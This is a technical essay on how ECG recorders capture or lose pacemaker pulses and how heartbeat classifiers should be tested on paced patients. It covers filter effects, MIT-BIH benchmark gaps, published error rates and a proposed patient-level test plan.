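A pacing pulse has a very steep rising edge, a slight droop and a steep fall. A weaker phase of opposite polarity follows, so that no net charge remains in the heart tissue. The size of the signal at the skin depends mainly on the wiring. In unipolar pacing, current flows from the tip of the wire back to the metal case of the pacemaker, across much of the chest. In bipolar pacing, it returns to a ring about a centimetre from the tip. *Detecting and Distinguishing Cardiac Pacing Artifacts*, by the chip maker Analog Devices, puts unipolar artefacts at up to several hundred millivolts and a couple of milliseconds. Bipolar artefacts, which are now much more common, average 1 mV and 0.5 ms, making them about as tall as an ordinary QRS complex but only about 1/200 as long in duration.

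The MIT-BIH recordings have 360 samples a second, or one every 2.8 ms. At that rate, a recorder without a filter would miss about 82% of 0.5 ms pacemaker pulses, because they would fall entirely between samples.

A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, spreads the pulse out so that a sample is more likely to catch part of it, but it also makes the pulse much smaller. For the simplest kind, a single-pole filter with a cut-off frequency *f*, a rectangular pulse of duration *T* reaches this share of its original height:

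height = 1 − e^(−2π*fT*).

With *T* = 0.0005 seconds, the results are:

| Cut-off | Height left |
|---|---|
| 40 Hz | 12% |
| 100 Hz | 27% |
| 150 Hz | 38% |
| 200 Hz | 47% |
| 300 Hz | 61% |
| 400 Hz | 72% |

A 40 Hz filter shrinks a 1 mV bipolar artefact to 0.12 mV, the size of a small P wave. It shrinks a 200 mV unipolar artefact to 24 mV, which is still much larger than the signal from any heartbeat. The recorded height also depends on when the samples are taken. With a 150 Hz filter and 360 samples a second, the tallest sample of each pulse can be anywhere from about 4% to 38% of the original height, so identical pulses look different from beat to beat and some seem to be missing.

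Real recorders chain several filters, which can distort the pulse's shape further. In *Car Seats with Capacitive ECG Electrodes Can Detect Cardiac Pacemaker Spikes*, Uguz, Dettori and colleagues (2020) passed an ideal 0.5 ms pulse through a simulation of their recorder, which kept frequencies between 0.7 and 140 Hz. The pulse came out smaller and wider, with a tail that made it look like a QRS complex. They then recorded 20 patients through their clothes, using electrodes in a car seat. On a measure that, like F1, combines sensitivity and PPV, their pulse-detection program scored 0.78 to 0.88 for unipolar pulses but only 0.32 to 0.49 for bipolar ones. They used a bedside monitor's pulse detector as the reference, so they couldn't count pulses that it missed.

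Ordinary hospital ECGs have the same problem. For *A low-pass filter of 300 Hz improved the detection of pacemaker spike* (2019), researchers recorded 88 pacemaker patients at each of the six cut-offs in the table above. Two medical practitioners looked for atrial and ventricular pacing, and the researchers compared their readings with the pacemakers' settings. These are the results for bedside ECGs:

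| Pacing to be found | AUC at 150 Hz | AUC at 300 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Ventricular | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The readers were barely better than chance at recognising atrial pacing at 150 Hz, which the researchers describe as the current cut-off. Even at 300 Hz, the best cut-off, their sensitivity was 59.4% and their specificity 85.7%. These percentages match 38 of the 64 patients with atrial pacing and 18 of the 21 others with dual-chamber devices. Ventricular pacing is probably easier to recognise because the wide QRS complex is a second clue. The study tested human readers, so a program might do better or worse on the same recordings.

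*A software-based pacemaker pulse detection and paced rhythm classification algorithm* reports much better results, with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a PPV of 99.5% for single pulses, using ECGs with a 150 Hz filter and 500 samples a second. But the program could compare twelve leads, and the figures appear to come from the same 1,108 paced ECGs that its developers used to build it. A patch that records one lead at 128 samples a second provides far less data for detecting pulses.

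### Detecting the pulse separately

Looking for pulses before the recorder filters the signal and reduces its sampling rate is more reliable. Luo, Johnston and Hong tested this in 2008 on 51 pacemaker patients in *Performance Study of Digital Pacer Spike Detection as Sampling Rate Changes*. They built a detector for each of three sampling rates, tuned all three on 25 patients and evaluated them on the other 26. They also ran the detectors on six ECGs recorded while people without pacemakers were moving.

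| Samples per second | Sensitivity | PPV | False pulses in the six moving ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 77.5% | 90.3% | 179 |
| 8,000 | 95.4% | 99.8% | 0 |
| 32,000 | 99.5% | 100% | 0 |

The detector with the lowest sampling rate did worst, even though it used all the leads and the other detectors used only two at a time. It also merged the two ventricular pulses of biventricular pacing into one. Lead choice still mattered at the highest sampling rate. On the test patients, that detector found every pulse with leads II and V5 but only 96.6% with leads I and V6. The researchers worked for the company that made the recorder.

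In *Precise Pacing Artefact Detection* (2016), Jurco, Plesinger and colleagues compared recordings at 25,000 and 5,000 samples a second in 19 people with biventricular devices. The sensitivity of their preferred method fell from 100% to 81.9% at the lower rate. This probably exaggerates the loss, because they counted a detection only if it was within 2 ms of the hand-placed mark, and at the lower rate the accepted detections were 1.45 ms away on average. Reducing the rate also widened pulses, from 1 ms to 1.6 ms in one example. Even at the higher rate there were false detections, mostly because some pacemakers send out small extra pulses to measure breathing.

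The largest test of pacemaker pulse detection is by the monitor manufacturer Mindray. *A Real-time Digital Pacemaker Pulse Detection Algorithm* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that looks for pairs of steep edges in two channels at 32,000 samples a second, then checks the width, height and shape of each candidate. On 310,519 pulses from 162 patients, its sensitivity and PPV both exceeded 99%. An average patient contributed about 0.6% of the pulses, so the detector could have missed every pulse in one such patient and still had a sensitivity above 99%.

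Dedicated pulse detectors are not always sensitive enough for modern pacemakers. The monitor standard that Analog Devices quotes requires a visible mark only for pulses between 2 and 700 mV, although the average bipolar artefact is 1 mV. The company's own chip detects pulses as small as 0.4 mV and searches three leads at once. Spacelabs Healthcare lists a nominal sensitivity of 7 mV for the pulse detector in its Lifecard CF Holter recorder. The recorder's ECG channel only captures frequencies up to 40 Hz and stores 128 samples a second, so a typical bipolar pulse could go undetected and leave almost no trace in the ECG.

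A pacemaker pulse detector, however accurate, helps the classifier only if the classifier receives its output. The detector may store pulse times in a separate channel, which can easily be lost when someone exports the ECG as a plain list of voltages. An assessor should check the exported file as well as the recorder's specifications.

### When the recorder edits the artefact

Many monitors alter the signal after they detect a pacemaker pulse. According to its manual, GE's ApexPro telemetry system has a pacemaker mode that removes leftover pulse energy from the ECG and draws an artificial spike. The manual warns that all these spikes look alike and that nobody should interpret their size or shape. Uguz and colleagues found that a Philips monitor similarly replaced the part of the waveform containing the pulse with an ideal spike.

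Some monitors draw a spike on the trace wherever they detect a pacing pulse, which is an easy clue for a classifier to learn. A network trained on these recordings may learn to recognise the manufacturer's symbol instead of the pacing artefact, and then fail on recordings from a device that doesn't add the symbol. The monitor can also mistake a burst of interference for a pacing pulse and draw the same spike before a natural beat, or miss a real pulse and draw nothing.

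Removing the artefact without drawing anything in its place avoids this, but the cut can damage the heartbeat. Jurco and colleagues explain that the start of a pulse is easy to find, but the end of its weaker second phase is not, and may lie inside the QRS complex. Cutting too little leaves a remnant in the signal, while cutting too much changes the width or shape of the beat the classifier must label. The assessor therefore needs to know whether the recorder left, removed or redrew the artefacts, and whether the training recordings were treated the same way.

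### How the misreadings arise

A paced beat can look like a natural abnormality when the recording doesn't show the pacing spikes. *ECG filter settings and detection of pacemaker spikes* shows one patient's ECG at two filter settings. At 40 Hz, it looks like left bundle branch block, but at 150 Hz, atrial and ventricular spikes appear before each QRS complex. Losing the spikes can therefore move a paced beat from AAMI class Q to class N or V. GE's telemetry software labels a ventricular-looking beat "V-paced" only if it detects a ventricular pacing pulse.

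Timing only partly distinguishes paced beats from the heart's own ventricular beats. A beat from a VVI pacemaker comes late, which distinguishes it from a premature ventricular beat but not from a ventricular escape beat. A DDD pacemaker can follow the atria when they speed up. If the patient climbs stairs and the atria reach 120 beats a minute, the pacemaker may pace the ventricles at the same rate, producing wide beats that a simple rule would report as ventricular tachycardia.

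An unfiltered pacing pulse is steeper than any heartbeat, so a QRS detector can easily mistake it for one. London Health Sciences Centre, a Canadian hospital, warns its staff that a monitor without pacemaker mode switched on may count spikes as extra beats and fail to detect a slow heart rate. GE Healthcare says staff may have to switch on pacemaker detection by hand on some monitors. Counting pulses as beats also distorts the timing features. If an atrial pulse comes 0.2 seconds before each QRS complex and the detector counts both, a steady interval of 0.8 seconds becomes alternating intervals of 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, and half the "beats" look premature.

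A pacemaker can go on firing when the heart no longer responds, and a monitor that counts the pulses may display a heart rate of 60 for a patient in asystole. GE warns in its manual that this can happen even with pacemaker mode on. In the manual for its ST/AR arrhythmia algorithm, Philips warns that if a patient's pacemaker has not yet needed to fire, the software may count the pacemaker's first pulses as QRS complexes. Philips suggests setting the low-rate alarm at or slightly above the pacemaker's basic rate, so that staff are alerted when pacing starts and can check that the monitor is reading it correctly. It also warns that the much stronger pulses of external pacemakers severely compromise arrhythmia monitoring. A classifier intended for bedside use needs to check whether a QRS complex follows each pulse.

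Monitors can also make the opposite error and miss real heartbeats. A monitor manual's section on pacemaker detection warns that the monitor can falsely report asystole when the electrical overshoot from a pulse overlaps the QRS complex. *False Asystole Alarms Post-Temporary Pacemaker Placement Due to Pseudo-fusion* (2020) describes an infant whose monitor repeatedly signalled asystole after surgery to place temporary pacing wires. Adjusting both the pacemaker and the monitor reduced the alarms. Software that blanks out every pulse to avoid counting it as a heartbeat could cause the same problem by deleting a real heartbeat that overlaps the pulse.

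**Regular pacing hides atrial fibrillation.** If the pacemaker drives the ventricles at a fixed rate, the RR intervals are regular even while the atria fibrillate. The only remaining sign is the absence of real P waves, which is much harder to see in a noisy single-lead recording. A falsely detected atrial pulse makes the fibrillation even easier to miss, because it suggests that the pacemaker is controlling the atria. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog describes a stroke patient whose earlier ECG the computer had labelled "Electronic Atrial Pacer". The doctor accepted this reading, but the tracing had no atrial spikes and probably showed atrial fibrillation.

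## Testing the classifier on patients with pacemakers

Most tests on the MIT-BIH database cannot reveal these errors, because researchers normally exclude its four recordings with paced beats (102, 104, 107 and 217). MEDTEQ's *IEC 60601-2-47 (AAMI/ANSI EC 57) Databases* notes that tests under the international standard for Holter systems normally exclude them too.

### What the benchmark leaves out

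PhysioNet gives these beat counts for the four recordings:

| Recording | Patient | Paced | Fusion of paced and natural | Normal | Ventricular ectopic | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Woman, 84 | 2,028 | 56 | 99 | 4 | 0 |
| 104 | Woman, 66 | 1,380 | 666 | 163 | 2 | 18 |
| 107 | Man, 63 | 2,078 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| 217 | Man, 65 | 1,542 | 260 | 244 | 162 | 0 |
| Total | | 7,028 | 982 | 506 | 227 | 18 |

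These recordings contain 8,028 of the database's 8,043 class Q beats. The other 15 come from five recordings and are unpaced beats that the cardiologists could not classify. The seven class Q beats in DS2, the usual test set, are all of this kind, so results for "all five AAMI classes" on DS2 include no paced beats.

AAMI's original reason for leaving out the recordings applied only to monitors that detect pacing pulses with special circuits. In the 1998 edition of its testing standard, AAMI explained that the signal in these recordings is too poor for such monitors. According to PhysioNet's *Introduction* to the database, the tapes did not preserve the height and duration of the pacing artefacts well enough for the usual real-time detectors, although detectors designed for tape can still use them.

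AAMI told makers of monitors with these circuits to leave out the four recordings, along with two from another database. For devices meant to read paced ECGs without separate pulse detection, it required results on them but excluded those results from the pooled totals. A neural network that receives plain voltages belongs to the second group if its intended use includes paced patients, so under that edition its developer should report results on the four recordings separately. Moody and Mark also ask anyone who uses the database to state which recordings they excluded.

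According to the same edition, the available databases contain no representative sample of paced patients. Four people recorded in the 1970s are far too few, and none can have had biventricular or left bundle branch area pacing, which came into use later. Even if a classifier worked in all four, the lower confidence limit for its success rate would be 47%.

The recordings are still a useful first check if the developer keeps them out of training. The man in recording 107 has complete heart block, and his pacemaker paces his ventricles for the whole half hour. A classifier that labeled his paced beats as class V would report more than 2,000 ectopic beats. At 68 to 82 beats a minute, his rhythm is too slow for ventricular tachycardia, so a test that counted only tachycardia alarms would miss the error. Recordings 104 and 217 switch between paced and natural rhythm dozens of times. In 104, the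 pacemaker's rate is close to the patient's own, which explains the many fusion beats.

An assessor can also check whether the classifier finds true ectopic beats among paced ones, but 221 of the 227 ectopic beats come from the two men.

### Recognising four people

Some researchers keep the paced recordings but mistakenly split the beats at random, so all four patients appear in both the training and test sets. With an 80/20 split, about 1,660 of the paced beats in recording 107 go into training and about 420 into testing. The network can then classify the test beats well by recognising features of this man's ECG instead of features of paced beats in general.

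A program that recognised these four people and labelled all their beats Q, without using any information about pacing, would find 99.8% of the Q beats in the database. Its PPV would be 91.6% and its F1 0.96. If the test set had equal numbers of beats from each class, its F1 would rise to 0.98, because few of the N and V beats in such a set come from these patients.

Ge, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Pacing Electrocardiogram Detection With Memory-Based Autoencoder and Metric Learning*, report an F1 of 0.983 for class Q on MIT-BIH. They balanced the classes before splitting the data, tested on 600 beats, and do not describe a split by patient. The network could have reached this score by recognising the patients, so the score doesn't establish whether it learned anything about pacing.

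As another shortcut, a network could identify half of the paced patients from the position of their electrodes. The two women had surgical dressings that prevented the usual placement for lead II, so the first signal in their recordings, 102 and 104, is lead V5. The first signal is lead II in the other 46 recordings except 114, where the two signals are swapped. Ge and colleagues write that every recording contains lead II and that they used only this lead, but recordings 102 and 104 don't have it.

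*High quality ECG dataset based on MIT-BIH recordings for improved heartbeats classification* (2024) builds a set of beats from all 48 recordings and reports an accuracy of 99.24%. Before treating such a figure as evidence about pacemakers, an assessor should check whether each paced patient's beats were used only for training or only for testing. Splitting by patient avoids testing the classifier on patients it was trained on, but leaves at most four paced patients to test on.

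### Errors in hospital ECG software

Most of the clinical evidence concerns older software that follows written rules. In *Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm*, Poon, Okin and Kligfield (2005) examined 4,297 consecutive ECGs at a university hospital. Cardiologists checked each rhythm statement from the hospital's GE software.

| | ECGs | Rhythm statements that needed revision |
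|---|---|---|
| Paced | 343 | 258 (75.2%) |
| Not paced | 3,954 | 307 (7.8%) |

Paced ECGs were 8% of the total but accounted for 46% of the wrong statements. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog reproduces the study's breakdown of the errors, which overlap:

- The software failed to report an evident underlying rhythm, such as atrial fibrillation, in 138 of the 343 paced ECGs (40.2%).
- It recognised dual-chamber pacing in only 73 of 260 ECGs (28.1%), and usually called the rest ventricular pacing.
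- It missed the pacemaker completely in 35 ECGs (10.2%).

The 75.2% includes cases where the software confused dual-chamber with ventricular pacing, which Poon and colleagues considered relatively minor, so it is not a rate of dangerous errors. Missing atrial fibrillation is much more serious, so an assessor should count missed cases separately.

Kligfield said the main problem was the very small signal from modern pacemakers, according to the hospital where the study took place (NewYork-Presbyterian, 2005). The manufacturer was already redesigning its hardware and software, so these percentages should not be applied to current machines. Poon and colleagues then dropped the paced patients from the rest of their analysis because pacemaker detection raises special problems, so the study's detailed results cover only unpaced patients.

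Guglin and Datwani (2007), in *Electrocardiograms with pacemakers*, found that cardiologists had to revise 61.3% of the computer's readings of paced ECGs, and that the computer missed the pacemaker in 18.4% of those ECGs.

Newer studies show that such errors still occur, but not how often. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) compared a Spacelabs machine's readings with those of cardiologists in 526 people and found the machine wrong in about 39%. Two of the five misread ECGs printed in the article are from men with pacemakers. The machine read one man's dual-chamber pacing as atrial flutter with right bundle branch block, and the other's paced rhythm as left bundle branch block. The study counts pacing errors together with other arrhythmia errors, so it gives no separate error rate for paced patients.

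A much larger study, *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Sahashi, Chugh and Ouyang, 2025), compared the GE software's first report with the physician's final one for 159,630 ECGs from 2011 to 2023. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports. They added the term "electronic ventricular pacemaker" to 3.6%, which is about 5,700 ECGs if that is a share of all reports.

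Sahashi and colleagues counted any difference in the text, so in some of the 5,700 cases the physician may have only replaced one description of pacing with another, rather than adding a pacemaker the software had missed. Someone would have to reread a sample of the changed reports to find out how many were real misses. In Poon and colleagues' study, pacemakers were completely missed in only 0.8% of all ECGs.

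### What learned classifiers achieve

Ge and colleagues also collected ten-second, twelve-lead ECGs from 400 people with paced rhythms and 400 without. They trained a network to tell the two groups apart using an autoencoder, which learns to compress a signal and then reconstruct it. During training, the autoencoder stores typical features of one kind of ECG, and it then reconstructs every new ECG from those features. If the stored features come from paced ECGs, it reconstructs unpaced ones poorly, and the size of the error helps the network classify the ECG.

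The network had a sensitivity of 92.5%, a PPV of 91.2% and an F1 of 0.918. An ordinary convolutional network had an F1 of 0.908. The test set was a quarter of the data, about 200 ECGs, so the difference may be only about two ECGs.

Half of the people in this collection had paced rhythms, which inflates the PPV. If the test set had the same balance, the specificity was about 91%. At the 8% prevalence in Poon and colleagues' hospital, the PPV would fall to about 47%, so more than half of the "paced" results would be wrong. Ge and colleagues also kept only good-quality recordings. In one of their paced examples, lead II shows no obvious spike, so the program had to use other leads, which a watch or single-channel patch doesn't have.

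Watanabe, Sobue and Takeda report a smaller experiment in *Standard Poster Abstracts for the 17th Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society (APHRS)* (2025). They trained a classifier on 540 ECGs in six classes, an average of 90 per class. In internal validation, its sensitivity for pacemaker ECGs was 79.0% and its PPV was 82.2%. It missed about one paced ECG in five, even though the validation data came from the same source as the training set.

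An older, rule-based program did better on its own test data. *A software-based pacemaker pulse detection and paced rhythm classification algorithm* reports a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 99.9% for identifying paced ECGs. The test used 13,155 ECGs, of which 2,190 were paced and 1,686 contained spike noise or muscle artefacts. The comparison is rough because the studies used different recordings. Still, a developer should show that a new network beats a simple pulse detector on the same ECGs before replacing the detector.

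None of these results shows that a classifier can diagnose arrhythmias in paced patients. Recognising a pacemaker is easier than finding atrial fibrillation under regular pacing or a ventricular ectopic beat among wide paced beats.

### Exclude, abstain or train

A developer can exclude paced patients in the labelling, make the classifier abstain when it detects pacing, or train and validate it on paced patients. The first two policies work only if a person or a program recognises the paced ECGs. This table applies the published error rates to 1,000 ECGs, of which 80 are paced:

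| Method | Paced ECGs recognised | Paced ECGs missed | Unpaced ECGs wrongly called paced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE software studied by Poon and colleagues | 72 | 8 | Not given |
| Rule-based pulse detector | 78 | 2 | 1 |
| Network by Ge and colleagues | 74 | 6 | 82 |
| Classifier by Watanabe and colleagues | 63 | 17 | Not given |

The easiest policy is to exclude ECGs with paced rhythms. A recent example is Tempus ECG-PH, a related type of ECG software that the FDA cleared in August 2026. It looks for signs of high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Hodson (2026), in *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*, reports that it is for people aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness and no known history of the condition. It should not be used on ECGs with paced rhythms.

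A clinic would struggle to enforce that rule from the ECG alone, because recorders often fail to capture the pacing artefact. Software like the program that Poon and colleagues studied would miss about one paced ECG in ten. Asking patients whether they have a pacemaker and checking their medical records would catch most of these, but some patients are too ill to answer and others had their pacemaker implanted at a different hospital.

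Excluding "paced rhythms" removes an ECG only if the pacemaker is firing, while excluding "patients with pacemakers" also removes people whose pacemaker is inactive. A clinic can use its records to exclude patients with pacemakers, but excluding paced rhythms is harder, especially in a two-week patch recording where pacing may start on the third day.

Even if a developer excludes patients with pacemakers, some paced ECGs will reach the classifier, so the developer needs to test what it does with them. A false report of bundle branch block may lead only to an unnecessary appointment, but a false report of a normal heart rate during pacemaker failure could be fatal. Excluding these patients also makes the classifier less useful. In the San Francisco alarm study, 10.4% of intensive care patients had ventricular pacing, and a hospital can't leave them unmonitored.

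**Abstention** means that the classifier withholds its label when a pulse detector in the software finds pacing. Ideally, the detector works on the signal before filtering. *Paced ECG analysis in mobile cardiac monitor* (2016) describes a phone-based recorder that takes 20,000 samples a second. Its detector found 86.6% of pacing pulses, with a positive predictive value of 99.6%.

Whether that is good enough depends on how the missed pulses are distributed among patients. A 30-second recording can contain dozens of pulses, and the classifier abstains if even one is detected. Missing one pulse in seven therefore hardly matters if the misses are scattered. But if one patient in seven has pulses that are too small to detect, the classifier will never abstain for those patients. Developers should report the share of patients in whom the detector missed every pulse.

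Software built to clean up paced ECGs may not work as a check for pacing on all ECGs. *Automated Detection and Removal of Pacing Artifacts from ECG Signal* (Dhar, Kewalramani and Tereshchenko, 2026) describes research software for twelve-lead ECGs that removes frequencies below 120 Hz, which suppresses most of the QRS complex, then combines the leads and looks for sharp peaks. In validation on 273 paced ECGs, its sensitivity for artefacts was 98.4% and its specificity was 76.5%, and a user had to help with 17.2% of the files. If the same specificity applied to whole recordings from unpaced people, the software would wrongly flag 216 of the 920 unpaced ECGs in the example above. Dhar and colleagues also warn that it may miss small atrial artefacts.

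A pacemaker can itself cause false detections of pacing. According to Analog Devices, the signals that a detector can mistake for pacing include pulses that test the pacemaker's wires and signals that transmit data. A classifier might then leave a natural rhythm unlabelled even when the pacemaker is not pacing. This is safer than mislabelling a paced rhythm, but the patient still gets no result.

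Abstaining for a whole recording can waste a lot of usable data. In recording 102, the pacemaker is inactive for only 82 seconds, but in a patient who needs pacing only at night it would be inactive all day. A Holter classifier can abstain only for the paced stretches and report how much of the recording it analysed. The report must not present the unanalysed stretches as free of arrhythmia. On Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, K. Wang points out that atrial fibrillation carries the same risk of clots in paced patients as in others. According to the blog, many conventional programs don't try to identify the atrial rhythm during ventricular pacing, so a doctor may wrongly take the lack of a finding as reassurance.

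**Training on paced patients** is the only one of these policies that lets the classifier diagnose them, but it also requires the most data. The collections described above contain hundreds or thousands of paced ECGs, but these are all twelve-lead, so they can't replace labelled Holter or patch recordings.

The developer also needs better labels than class Q, which mixes paced beats with unclassifiable ones. Separate labels for atrial pacing, ventricular pacing and fusion would show which kind of beat causes errors. The atrial rhythm needs its own label, because a patient can have atrial fibrillation and ventricular pacing at the same time. After adding paced patients to the training data, the developer should repeat the tests on unpaced patients, because a network that has learned to label wide beats "paced" may start to miss natural ventricular beats.

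A clinic that records short ECGs with staff present can reasonably exclude patients with pacemakers if the staff check for the devices. Abstention suits Holter and patch recorders that have a reliable pacing-pulse detector. A bedside monitor's classifier should be trained and validated on paced patients, because neither exclusion nor abstention would protect them.

### A test plan

The plan below treats each patient as one test. Before testing starts, the developer defines success for a patient, for example as labelling at least 95% of the patient's beats correctly and never falsely reporting ventricular tachycardia. The classifier has to succeed in enough patients that the lower confidence limit for its success rate is above 90%.

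With 29 patients, this requires success in every one. That is a harsh test for a good classifier: one that truly succeeds in 98% of patients would pass only 56% of the time. With 61 patients, the plan can allow two failures, and the same classifier would pass 88% of the time. The larger number is therefore a sensible target for each main type of pacing:

| Type of pacing | Patients | Errors to look for |
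|---|---|---|
| Right ventricle only | 61 | Paced beats labelled as ventricular ectopic beats |
| Atrium only | 61 | Atrial pulses counted as heartbeats |
| Dual-chamber | 61 | False ventricular tachycardia when the pacemaker follows a fast atrial rate |
| Biventricular | 61 | Two ventricular pulses counted as two heartbeats |
| Conduction-system | 61 | Paced beats reported as bundle branch block |

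This comes to 305 patients. An ordinary validation study is unlikely to include enough patients with each pacing type. Among 1,000 patients, about 80 might have paced ECGs. With the mix that Poon and colleagues found, about 61 would have dual-chamber pacing, leaving only 19 for all the other types, so the developer will probably have to recruit at pacemaker clinics. The intended use should exclude any type too rare to reach the target.

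Several other conditions need results of their own, but the same patients can count towards more than one of them:

- **Wiring.** Unipolar and bipolar pacing need separate results because their artefacts differ so much in size. Unipolar patients may be hard to find, and with only 29 of them the plan can't allow any failures.
- **Recorder and ECG lead.** Every patient should wear the intended recorder. A second recorder with a high sampling rate can show which pulses the first one lost.
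- **Atrial fibrillation under regular pacing.** At least 61 patients should have this combination if the classifier is meant to detect atrial fibrillation. If it reports only "ventricular pacing", that counts as a miss.
- **Intermittent pacing.** At least 61 recordings should contain both paced and natural beats. The developer should report errors near the switches separately, because fusion beats are common there and a good average over the whole recording can hide them.

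Cardiologists can't provide reliable reference labels from the ECG alone if the pacing artefacts are missing. The pacemaker's settings show which chambers it can pace, but not which beats it paced. Most pacemakers can send a marker for each paced or detected beat to a programmer, the device clinics use to adjust pacemakers. Recording these markers alongside the ECG gives the correct label for most beats. Cardiologists still need to judge the atrial rhythm and check whether each pacing pulse triggered a heartbeat.

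During a clinic visit, staff can also compare pacemaker settings in the same person. Where it is safe, they can briefly change the pacing rate or the AV delay and record natural, paced and fusion beats within minutes. These recordings don't count as extra patients, but because the electrodes and the heart stay the same, any change in the classifier's errors must come from the pacing.

The test should also cover recordings made before and after a pacemaker adjustment. *The Use of Machine Learning Algorithms in the Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Resynchronization Therapy* provides a useful design. It describes a network trained to separate effective from ineffective biventricular pacing, with the data divided into training and test sets in three ways: by beat, so that every recording contributes to both sets; by recording; and by patient. Comparing results from the last two splits would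 show how much the network benefits from training on another recording of the same patient.

**Pacemaker malfunction** needs a separate test because a classifier that labels working pacemakers well may fail when one stops working. A pulse may fail to trigger a heartbeat, the pacemaker may fire without regard to the natural rhythm, or it may not fire when the heart needs it. *TBC*, a method for doctors who check ECGs from pacemaker patients, looks for three warning signs:

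| Sign | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Tachycardia with pacing spikes | Assess the patient |
| Bradycardia without spikes | Refer urgently for a pacemaker check |
| "Chaos", with spikes unrelated to the heartbeats | Refer urgently for a pacemaker check |

The method was validated on 151 ECGs from normal and faulty pacemakers. All three signs depend on whether pacing spikes are visible, so a classifier can't apply the method if its recorder loses the spikes. The classifier can still detect a pause or a slow heart rate, and the test should at least require it to do so.

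Real malfunctions are rare, but routine checks can produce some of the same patterns. Staff often lower the pulse strength until a pulse no longer triggers a heartbeat, which gives a short example of failed pacing. Placing a magnet over most pacemakers makes them fire at a fixed rate regardless of natural beats, as if they had failed to sense them. The pass mark for a bedside monitor should be stricter than for the other tests, because the monitor may give the only warning that a patient's heart has stopped. Detecting the failure in all of 59 patients would put the lower confidence limit for sensitivity at 95%. Planned episodes don't reproduce every real fault, so the developer should add recordings of actual malfunctions when hospitals can supply them.

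## Training methods meant to improve transfer

If a classifier does badly on new patients or a new recorder, the developer may offer a version trained differently. The assessor should first find out what data that version needs from the new hospital. *TransECG-SSL* (Ayyub, Haider and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three approaches. Transfer learning usually retrains the classifier on labelled recordings from the new source, domain adaptation uses unlabelled recordings from that source, and domain generalisation uses no data from it. A hospital that can't label its own recordings should disregard transfer learning scores.

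### Timing relative to the patient's own rhythm

Dividing each interval by the patient's own average helps a classifier recognise a beat that is early for that patient. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* uses the average of the neighbouring intervals for this, and also gives the network the intervals before and after the beat.

*A Detector for Premature Atrial and Ventricular Complexes* explains that timing carries over well because finding R peaks depends less on the patient and is less affected by noise than measuring a beat's shape. But the classifier still needs shape to tell class S from class V.

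How much RR intervals help depends on what the network already receives. In De Waele and colleagues' test, adding them raised a convolutional network's balanced accuracy by more than 20 points but made almost no difference for a transformer that already received the time of each sample.

The assessor should ask where the R peaks came from. The first of these papers took them from the MIT-BIH annotations, so its results don't include the errors a real detector would make. The assessor should also check the length of the averaging window, because during a long run of early atrial beats, a short window soon contains only those beats and the ratio returns to 1. A classifier that uses the next interval can't label a beat until the next one arrives, which delays a bedside alarm.

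### Adapting the classifier to one patient

A cardiologist compares a strange-looking beat with the patient's other beats. Patient adaptation lets a classifier do something similar. *Automatic ECG Classification Using Continuous Wavelet Transform and Convolutional Neural Network* describes an early version, which works like this:

1. The developer trains a general classifier on recordings from many other people.
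2. A doctor labels the first five minutes of the new patient's recording, about 375 beats at 75 beats a minute.
3. The software trains a second, local classifier on those beats.
4. For each later beat, the software combines the two classifiers' answers, giving more weight to whichever tends to do better on beats of that kind.

De Chazal and Reilly (2006), in *A patient adapting heartbeat classifier using ECG morphology and heart-beat interval features*, changed the order of the steps to save work. Their general classifier labels the beats first, and an expert checks and corrects a fraction of them. The software then trains a local classifier on these beats, combines it with the general one and updates the labels. They found that performance rose with the amount of local training. Even a little training helped considerably when all the checked beats belonged to one class, presumably because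 a few normal beats are enough to show what is normal for that patient.

A later system by de Chazal, in *Heartbeat classification system using adaptive learning from selected beats*, sends the expert only the beats the classifier is least confident about. This saves more time, but beats that the classifier mislabels with high confidence may never reach the expert. Another group reported that hand-labelling 12 beats per recording, or about ten seconds of ECG, raised accuracy by 13.1% and PPV by 36.1%, averaged over several databases. These gains should carry over to a new hospital better than most, because the labels come from the new patient on the new recorder.

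Some developers avoid hand labelling by assuming that beats which closely match their neighbours are normal. In recording 232, 1,382 of 1,780 beats are supraventricular ectopic, so this assumption could teach the classifier that ectopic beats are normal. *I Vector Based Patient Adaptation* instead compresses each patient's waveforms into a short list of numbers and feeds that list into the middle of a general network. The developers then fine-tune the network for that patient.

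The scores of an adapted classifier cannot be compared directly with those of a general one, because the adapted classifier has already learned from every patient in its test. It is also tested on different recordings, usually only the last 25 minutes of each half hour. If the developer includes the first five minutes, the doctor's corrections to them inflate the score. With one sixth of its labels corrected, a classifier that is 90% accurate would appear to reach 91.7% without learning anything. For a fair comparison, the developer should run both classifiers on the same later minutes.

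Adaptation makes sense in a Holter laboratory, where a technician reviews the recording anyway, but a watch user has nobody to label the beats. Five minutes of recording may also contain no example of the arrhythmia that matters. Of the 16 recordings with S beats in DS2 (the usual MIT-BIH test set), ten have fewer than 30 in half an hour, or fewer than five in an average five minutes. The assessor should ask who labels the beats and how long it takes, then check whether the gain lasts after an electrode change.

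### Training that hides the patient's identity

Adversarial training tries to remove whatever identifies the patient. The network learns to label heartbeats while a second part tries to name the patient from the same internal features. Each part has a loss, a number that grows with its errors, and training minimises

total loss = beat loss − λ × patient loss.

Because of the minus sign, training favours features that help label beats but don't help identify patients. If the weight λ is too small, the features still contain the patient's identity, and if it is too large, the network also loses information about the beats. Developers can use the same method to remove information about the recorder or hospital.

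The beat-score method uses an adversarially trained beat classifier to help identify rhythms. The classifier slides along a ten-second ECG and scores each beat type at every step. These scores form an image, from which a second network identifies the rhythm. Adversarial training raised the method's F1 by 14.27% within MIT-BIH and by 4.97% in a test that the method's developers call cross-database.

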